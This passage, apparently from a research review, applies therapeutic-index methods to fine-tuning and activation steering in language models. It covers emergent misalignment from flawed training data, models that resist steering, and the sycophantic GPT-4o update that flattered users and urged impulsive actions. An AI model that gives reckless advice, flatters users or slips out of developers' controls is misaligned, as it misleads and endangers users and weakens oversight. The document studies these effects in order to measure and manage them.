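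This is probably partly because the benefit and harm endpoints overlap. The alignment test includes sentences about human safety, and a model that has learned to give patients reckless advice is likely to complete some of those sentences recklessly. TruthfulQA overlaps less with the task, and its results looked more like those for code. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful. Six of the seven had a safe checkpoint, and in four of the six it came after at least 90% of the fall in loss.

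### Sudden onset and fast recovery

If harm begins abruptly at some training step, a developer who had a warning could train almost up to that step. According to Rao and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the result, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior.

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on risky advice again. They also tried the opposite order. To look for a transition in the weights, they compared the adapter's direction of movement over the five steps before each point with its direction over the five steps after. They saw a sudden turn around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misalignment. The later phases had many turns, whether the training data were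 safe or risky.

This failure to find a marker doesn't rule out sharp transitions, since Rao and colleagues tested only one model on eight questions. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed close to the control until step 8 and then fell steeply. The measure can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. If every answer's score fell steadily from 50 to 10, the misalignment rate would jump as the scores passed 30.

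Even if each run changes sharply, the curve across runs may not be steep. If runs change at different steps, the share of harmful runs rises gradually, and a developer still can't know in advance when the next run will change. Without a reliable marker of the change, someone has to judge the model's outputs at several checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein mention a possible alternative from Fierro and Roger, who detected emergent misalignment by comparing weight updates with a known misaligned direction. The evidence for that method is limited to models with 7 billion weights.

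A little more training may not be enough to undo an overdose. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make a realigned model misaligned again. Longer answers contain more text to learn from, so 40 long examples may have been a larger dose than 40 short ones.

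### Harm that returns with longer training

Harm that is absent after one pass through the data can appear later. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found this while testing a method for preventing emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on bad financial advice and compared its activations with those of the reference model. They then selected 20 internal features linked to misalignment. Pushing the reference model along these features caused misalignment, and pushing the misaligned model the other way reduced it. They trained the reference model again, with a penalty whenever one of the 20 features moved past its reference value toward misalignment.

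Without the penalty, one pass through 5,900 examples raised misalignment from 0% to 40%. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%, and a much stronger one cut it to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced the return mainly to other features at the same layer or earlier. When they blocked some of these too, misalignment stayed lower.

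In pharmacological terms, the penalty made the training less potent at causing harm, but a large enough dose still caused it. After a single pass, this would have been indistinguishable from complete prevention. The 16 runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein found no misalignment from insecure code all ended after one pass, so more training might still have produced it.

### Share of flawed data

Developers can also keep the amount of training fixed and vary how much of the data is flawed. This axis has no effective dose, but it can show how much contamination a model tolerates.

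Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code, finance, health or law, using 6,000 examples each time. Between 10% and 90% of the examples were wrong, and each mixture had three seeds. They tested the models on 100 questions from the same domain and on unrelated questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment. They conclude that both performance and safety drop dramatically when just 10% of the data is wrong, but their own tables point to a much higher threshold. These are the results for obvious errors:

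| Flawed share | Code: poor or dangerous answers | Finance: dangerous answers | Law: dangerous answers | Finance: misaligned on unrelated questions | Law: misaligned on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 51% | 37% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49% | 72% | 87% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

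GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave poor or dangerous answers to 4% of the code questions, so the model trained on 10% flawed code was no worse. In finance and law, dangerous answers became common only when at least 50% of the training data was flawed, and misalignment on unrelated questions did not appear until 75%. At 90%, subtle errors caused more misalignment than obvious ones, reaching 38.9% in finance and 46.5% in law. Models trained on code gave no misaligned answers to unrelated questions at any level. The published misalignment figures for health aren't usable because they are identical to those for finance, probably due to a copying error.

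The share of excellent answers did fall sharply with 10% flawed data, for example from 89% without fine-tuning to 16% in finance. But the finance share was about 17% with 50% flawed data, so the flaws are unlikely to be the main cause. Fine-tuning on these examples may have changed the style of the answers in a way that the automated judge scored lower, even when the answers were correct. A model trained on 100% correct data would have helped settle this, but Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-4o without fine-tuning as their comparison.

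Because the total was always 6,000 examples, every increase in flawed examples was also a decrease in correct ones. Far fewer flawed examples can cause misalignment when no correct ones are mixed in. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight open model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of those examples, or 295, produced a similar or slightly higher rate. In the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, 600 flawed examples mixed with 5,400 correct ones caused no measurable misalignment. The models and data differ, but the comparison suggests that correct examples counteract flawed ones. A team should therefore report the number of flawed examples as well as their share.

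Flawed examples also differ in potency. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each one contributed to misalignment and trained models on selected subsets. One selection of 5% of the examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another to only 20%. The most potent examples differed between models.

When trained on only 1% of the examples, the model showed little misalignment. But 59 examples at 16 per step give only about four steps of training. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the most influential 1% to match the number of steps in a full run, most of the misalignment returned. Repeating the least influential 1% barely raised it. Misalignment therefore depended on both which examples the model saw and how long it trained on them.

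The kind of error also matters. Most experiments use synthetic answers that are deliberately wrong. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also tested human data with naturally occurring errors and reports only a small and inconsistent increase in misalignment. A limit based on deliberately wrong answers may be too strict for ordinary mistakes.

Finding no misalignment after training on flawed code calls for more caution, because a share of flawed code that looks harmless on ordinary questions may still cause misalignment when the prompt resembles the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat answers, then tested under a system prompt about coding. On average, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose, although on some questions they became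 less common.

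## Does the ratio hold in another context or model version?

The experiments with insecure code suggest that the harmful dose of an intervention can depend on the test setting. Developers would still like to measure a therapeutic index once and rely on it in other products and in the next version of the model. No study seems to have measured an index over successive versions. The closest evidence comes from experiments that tried an intervention in a new setting or on a related model, and in most of them the effective dose or the size of the effect changed.

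### What a new version changes

A drug is the same molecule in every patient, but with a new model version, both the intervention and the model receiving it can change.

The zero point moves because the new version becomes the reference model. If its developer optimized it against a reward model before release, it already contains part of the dose, much as a patient may enter a trial with some of the drug in the blood. KL divergence measured from the new version doesn't include that part.

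The typical size of the activations can also change, which makes the same steering vector a larger or smaller push relative to them. The vector's direction may fit the new model less well, and if the new model's activations have a different number of dimensions, the old vector can't be added to them. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at about the same KL divergence for two sizes of language model, but a new version may come with a new reward model trained on different preference data, which can move the peak. Finally, one model may respond more strongly than another to the same push.

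These changes affect the index differently. Suppose a steering vector has an ED50 of 4 and a TD10 of 20 in the old version, and the team uses a dose of 12:

| New version | ED50 | TD10 | Index | At the old dose of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds as before | 4 | 20 | 5 | Helps most cases, harm below 10% |
| Activations half as long | 2 | 10 | 5 | Harm above 10% |
| Vector fits less well | 14 | 20 | 1.4 | Helps fewer than half of cases |
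| Text breaks down sooner | 4 | 8 | 2 | Harm above 10% |

Halving the length of the activations doubles the relative steering strength of every coefficient. Both curves shift by the same factor, so the index stays at 5, but the old coefficient is now harmful. An unchanged index therefore doesn't justify keeping the same coefficient. If the team had recorded dose as relative steering strength, it would have found the same two doses as before.

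A vector that fits badly mainly shifts the benefit curve, because a large enough push in almost any direction will break the text. This shift changes the index whatever unit the dose is measured in.

### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Researchers usually calibrate steering in chat, where a model answers one message. Developers may then use the model as an agent, which repeatedly plans a step, calls a tool such as a search function, and reads the result. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured whole dose-response curves in both settings, using the same model, vector and set of about 200 task instructions. The agent's tools were dummies that returned fixed results.

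In four models, Pinto could compare the curves for a vector that adds refusals. An answer counted only if it was both a refusal and coherent. The half-effect dose is the midpoint of the fitted curve:

| Model | Half-effect dose in chat | Half-effect dose in agent | Agent dose as share of chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
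| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% (no clear shift) |

The last column can be compared across rows, unlike the raw doses. A developer who chose the half-effect dose for Qwen2.5-7B in chat would give the agent 1.6 times its half-effect dose. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure would give the agent about 17% less than its half-effect dose.

The increase in Llama is the least certain of the three shifts. Pinto's main analysis included some high doses at which the difference between the two settings was no larger with the real vector than with random ones. Without those doses, the estimated increase was 1.35 instead of 1.01, but its 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 1.59.

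The chat prompt also told the model to comply, while the agent prompt did not, so the tools were not the only difference between the two. A model told to comply may need a stronger push before it refuses, which could explain part of the fall in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Pinto discloses that an autonomous research loop ran the experiments under human direction, which makes independent replication especially useful.

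We can't tell how the index changed from shifts in the half-effect dose alone, because the index also depends on the harm curve. Pinto fitted coherence separately. In nine of ten combinations of model, vector and setting, the half-effect dose was clearly below the dose at which coherence had fallen halfway (the collapse dose). If we count collapse as the harm, the index was above 1 in those nine, but it could still differ between the chat and agent settings. If the collapse dose for Qwen2.5-7B were 66 in both settings, the index would rise from 2.0 in chat to 3.2 in the agent setting. If it instead fell by the same proportion as the half-effect dose, the index would stay at 2.0.

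The weights didn't change in this experiment, so it tests a new context rather than a new version. But the effective dose moved by more than a third in two models that were otherwise the same, so it may also move between versions.

### Why one dose is not enough

A simpler way to study transfer is to measure the effect of one dose in both settings and divide one effect by the other. Pinto used this ratio of effects in an earlier paper and now argues that it can't separate potency from efficacy.

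Suppose that at a dose of 10, a vector changes 20% of chat answers and 40% of agent answers, for a ratio of 2. Two very different pairs of Hill curves with a slope of 2 fit those numbers:

| What differs between chat and agent | Chat at dose 10 | Agent at dose 10 | Chat at dose 40 | Agent at dose 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potency: half-effect dose is 20 in chat, 12.2 in agent | 20% | 40% | 80% | 91% |
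| Efficacy: ceiling is 50% in chat, 100% in agent | 20% | 40% | 46% | 91% |

A developer can match the two settings by adjusting the dose if only the potency differs, but if the efficacy differs, no dose in chat can match the strongest effect in the agent. The measurements at dose 10 are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires a higher dose.

Pinto found that the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect depended heavily on the dose. For the refusal vector, it ranged from 10 to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.07 to 1.1 in Llama-3.1-8B. At one high dose in each model the ratio was close to 1, although the half-effect doses had moved in opposite directions in the two models. We would expect this near the top of two curves with similar ceilings, where a change in potency barely changes the effect.

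### A large shift that was an artifact

The largest increase in Pinto's data was in OLMo-2-7B, where the fitted half-effect dose for adding refusals rose from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 in the agent. This would mean the agent needed more than twice as much steering.

The agent's response rose to 99.5% at dose 30 and then dropped to about zero at dose 43, where only 2 of 200 agent answers were coherent. The software fitted a falling curve instead of a rising one and placed its midpoint between those two doses. Two answers were also too few to estimate the uncertainty at dose 43, so the software used the smallest uncertainty it allowed, which gave the least reliable point the most weight.

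The fitted curves put the agent's dose 20.4 units above chat's, but when Pinto instead looked for the dose at which the observed response first crossed 50%, the agent's was 3.6 units lower. Because the two methods disagree about the direction of the shift, Pinto considers it unidentified, leaves it out of the main conclusions and doesn't treat the crossing as a corrected estimate.

A comparison between model versions could easily go wrong in the same way. If the new version collapses at a lower dose, a sweep over the old doses may include that collapse, which may shift the fitted ED50 even if the model's response to low doses is unchanged. Plotting the share of coherent answers beside the benefit curve would expose the problem.

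### Looking for a conversion factor

Differences in activation length alone don't explain the change in dose. Pinto found that activations were 86–91% as long in the agent as in chat, so the same coefficient was larger relative to the activations in the agent. The half-effect dose should therefore have fallen in every model, but it rose in Llama-3.1-8B. Converting the doses to relative steering strength shrinks the fall in Qwen2.5-7B from 37% to about 30%, but increases the rise in Llama from 21% to 36%.

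The conversion works better for comparing different models. Across five combinations of model and vector, the half-effect doses in chat differed by a factor of only 2.7 after Pinto divided them by the length of the activations. Adding Gemma-3-12B increased the factor to 22, compared with 479 without the conversion. Relative steering strength is therefore a reasonable way to choose doses to test in a new model, but those doses still need to be tested.

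Another possible cause is that the unsteered activations already point partly along the steering vector, more in one setting than in the other. Pinto measured these differences, but a formula based on them predicted that Llama-3.1-8B would need about 40% less steering in the agent, and it actually needed 21% more. Building a new vector from the agent's activations didn't remove the shift in the one model where Pinto tried it.

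Pinto also developed a formula to predict the shift before the model writes any text. It ranked the first models perfectly, but it predicted that the half-effect dose in Gemma-3-12B would rise, and the dose fell by 38%. A formula that fits four or five models can fail on the next one, and so can a dose that was safe in four or five versions.

### Moving vectors between related models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, came closer to testing across model versions. They kept a model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning on math problems to train a steering vector for each layer. They then moved the vectors between a base model and variants trained further to follow instructions ("instruct") or do math.

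A score of 1 means that the borrowed vectors improved accuracy as much as the receiving model's own vectors did, and a score of 0 means that they did nothing:

| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to math | 0.36 | 0.32 | no math variant |
| Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | no math variant |
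| Instruct to math | 0.21 | 0.05 | no math variant |
| Math to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | no math variant |

Vectors taken from another model helped in 13 of the 14 cases, but their median gain was about a third of the gain from the model's own vectors. Moving vectors from a base model to its instruct version is probably the closest match to a product update, since the instruct version is the base model with further training. In that case, the vectors kept between 55% and 94% of the gain.

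These scores have the same weakness as Pinto's earlier ratio, because they come from one dose. A score of 0.55 could mean that the vector's direction no longer fits, or that the vector has lost potency and a larger coefficient might restore the gain. Sinii and colleagues also measured only the gain in accuracy, so their results don't show whether a larger coefficient would be safe.

If two models have activation lists of different lengths, researchers have to convert a vector from one before using it in the other. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes a way to do this between a small and a large model of the same family. The method multiplies the vector by a learned matrix and adds a constant vector. Because of the constant, doubling the original vector doesn't double the converted one, so the old coefficient has no clear meaning in the new model even if the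 direction transfers well.

Pinto summarizes a broader test by Agarwal (2026), who moved converted vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The win rate was 71% with the best strength for each pair, but the average effect was practically zero at a fixed strength. Pinto points out that choosing the best of several noisy results inflates the 71%, but the gap is consistent with each model needing its own dose.

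### Models that recover from steering

A new version may also resist steering more than the old one. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model can break off a wrong answer and start again while the steering is still active. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward an unrelated topic. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation.

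Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its answers and improved 3.8% of them by doing so. Four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, improved fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The counts include only announced restarts, so if models also return to the subject without saying so, resistance is more common than these figures suggest.

Recovery was most frequent at intermediate doses, because weak steering doesn't take the model off topic and very strong steering leaves it unable to write a coherent correction. Resistance therefore reduces the effect of steering in the middle of the dose range, where developers would hope to find a therapeutic window, but doesn't prevent collapse at the highest doses.

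At 3.8%, the effect on the index would be small. If the benefit curve has a Hill slope of 4 and every recovery cancels the benefit completely, the ED50 rises by only about 4%. The prompt can have a larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it improved 14.8% of its answers by restarting. Under the same assumptions, that would raise the ED50 by about 16%, with no change to the weights.

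McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between the models. They also can't tell whether larger models need higher doses, because they first adjusted the strength of each vector until the initial attempts averaged 30 out of 100. This adjustment removes the differences in potency that a study of the index would need to measure.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal blog post, describes an experiment closer to a comparison of therapeutic windows. It asked Gemma 3 models of several sizes "What type of bird is a caracara?" (a falcon) while steering them with a vector that came from the difference between activations at "owl" and at "hawk". The wanted effect was an answer containing "owl", a stand-in for a false belief, and the harm was a lower score on five simple coding questions. The window narrowed as the models got larger.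 The largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so their index would be below 1 if incoherence were the harm.

This is weak evidence for a general trend. With five coding questions, one extra mistake changes the score by 20 points. Gemma 3 also collapsed at an unusually low dose in Liu's experiment, so results from this family may not apply to others. The post's author suspects that large models store facts more redundantly, which would make false answers harder to induce than a change of tone. One commenter reported no clear limit with a different steering method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion weights. This test and the one by McKenzie and colleagues also compare models of different sizes, not successive versions of one model.

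### When an update moves the baseline

A new model version can behave differently even without an intervention. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

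The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* attributes the problem partly to the weight OpenAI's training gave to immediate "thumbs up" ratings. A thumbs-up is a proxy reward, so the episode resembles overoptimization. But the episode can't show where GPT-4o was on a dose-response curve, because that would take measurements at several doses.

A change like this could halve a therapeutic index even if steering worked as well as before. Suppose a team steers a model to correct mistaken users, and each unit of dose adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correction, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of answers that correct the user. The log-odds are zero at 50%, so the ED50 is the dose that raises them to zero. If the unsteered model corrects 20% of users, the steering has to add ln 4, or 1.39. If an update lowers that share to 5%, the steering has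 to add ln 19, or 2.94. The ED50 slightly more than doubles, and if the harm curve stays where it was, the index falls by about half.

The baseline rate of harm can also change, and an index based on extra risk would hide this. If the old version makes errors in 2% of answers at baseline and the new one in 10%, an extra risk of 10% corresponds to errors in about 12% of the old version's answers and 19% of the new one's, yet both versions could have the same index. A team should therefore also report total harm at the chosen dose.

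An index for "GPT-4o" would need a date or a version number, because the product name alone doesn't identify a version. Willison, in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, cites OpenAI's statement that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. If a company changes training techniques and system prompts at once, an outside team that measures a new index also can't tell which change was responsible. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to both among the planned fixes.

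### Predicting the next version's index

To find out whether an index holds across model versions, a team has to measure it in several of them with the same dose axis, endpoints, harm level and prompts. If a language model grades the answers, that model also has to stay the same, because a stricter grader would make a new version look more harmful. For steering, it makes sense to test the old vector to see whether the existing intervention still works, and also a vector rebuilt from the new model by the same recipe to see whether the method still works.

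Suppose the team has measured five versions and found indices of 4, 6, 3, 9 and 5 (invented numbers). An index is a ratio, so it is best to average the logarithms, which treats doubling and halving as changes of equal size. The natural logarithms are 1.39, 1.79, 1.10, 2.20 and 1.61. Their mean is 1.62, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 5.0, and their standard deviation is 0.415.

A 95% prediction interval gives a range for the next version's index:

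$$\exp\left(\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the logarithms, $s$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is the number of versions. The multiplier $t$ depends on $n$ and is 2.78 for five versions. The calculation gives 1.62 ± 1.26 on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to an index between 1.4 and 18.

A confidence interval for the average index is much narrower, at 3.0 to 8.4, because it leaves out the 1 under the square root, which accounts for how far a new version may differ from the average. A developer about to release one particular version needs the wider interval.

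If the spread stayed the same, measuring 20 versions would narrow the prediction interval to about 2.1 to 12, and measuring more would not narrow it much further. Better measurements might not help much either. The TD10 ratio in the invented sweep had an uncertainty range of about 2 to 3.2, and errors of that size would account for only about 8% of the variance between these five versions. Measurement error could account for most of the variance if the index were based on a rare harm.

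The formula assumes that the versions' indices are independent draws from the same lognormal distribution, and five values are too few to check this. It would give the same interval if the indices had arrived in the order 9, 6, 5, 4 and 3, even though the index would then be falling by about 23% per version and a simple trend line would predict about 2.3 for the next one. Results from five small updates are also weak evidence about a version with a new architecture.

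### What to measure at each release

In this example, the next version has about a 6% chance of an index below 2, even if all the assumptions hold. A team that needs at least a twofold margin therefore can't rely on the average of 5 and has to measure each version before release.

Checking the ratio in another context or model version doesn't always require a full dose sweep. If the planned dose helps at least half of the cases, the ED50 is no higher than that dose. If twice the planned dose harms at most 10%, the TD10 is no lower than twice the planned dose. Together, the two results put the index at 2 or more, as long as both effects rise with the dose.

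With 200 prompts at each dose, the team can conclude this with 95% confidence if it sees at least 113 benefits at the planned dose and at most 12 harms at twice that dose. These limits assume that the unsteered model shows no harm of this kind. The team could check that assumption and detect any shift in the baseline by running another 200 prompts at zero dose, for a total of 600 answers.

For fine-tuning, the team should repeat the check with several random seeds, because the safe number of steps can differ twofold between runs of the same model. A new version that fails either condition may still have a usable window at another dose, but the team would need to run a full sweep to find it.
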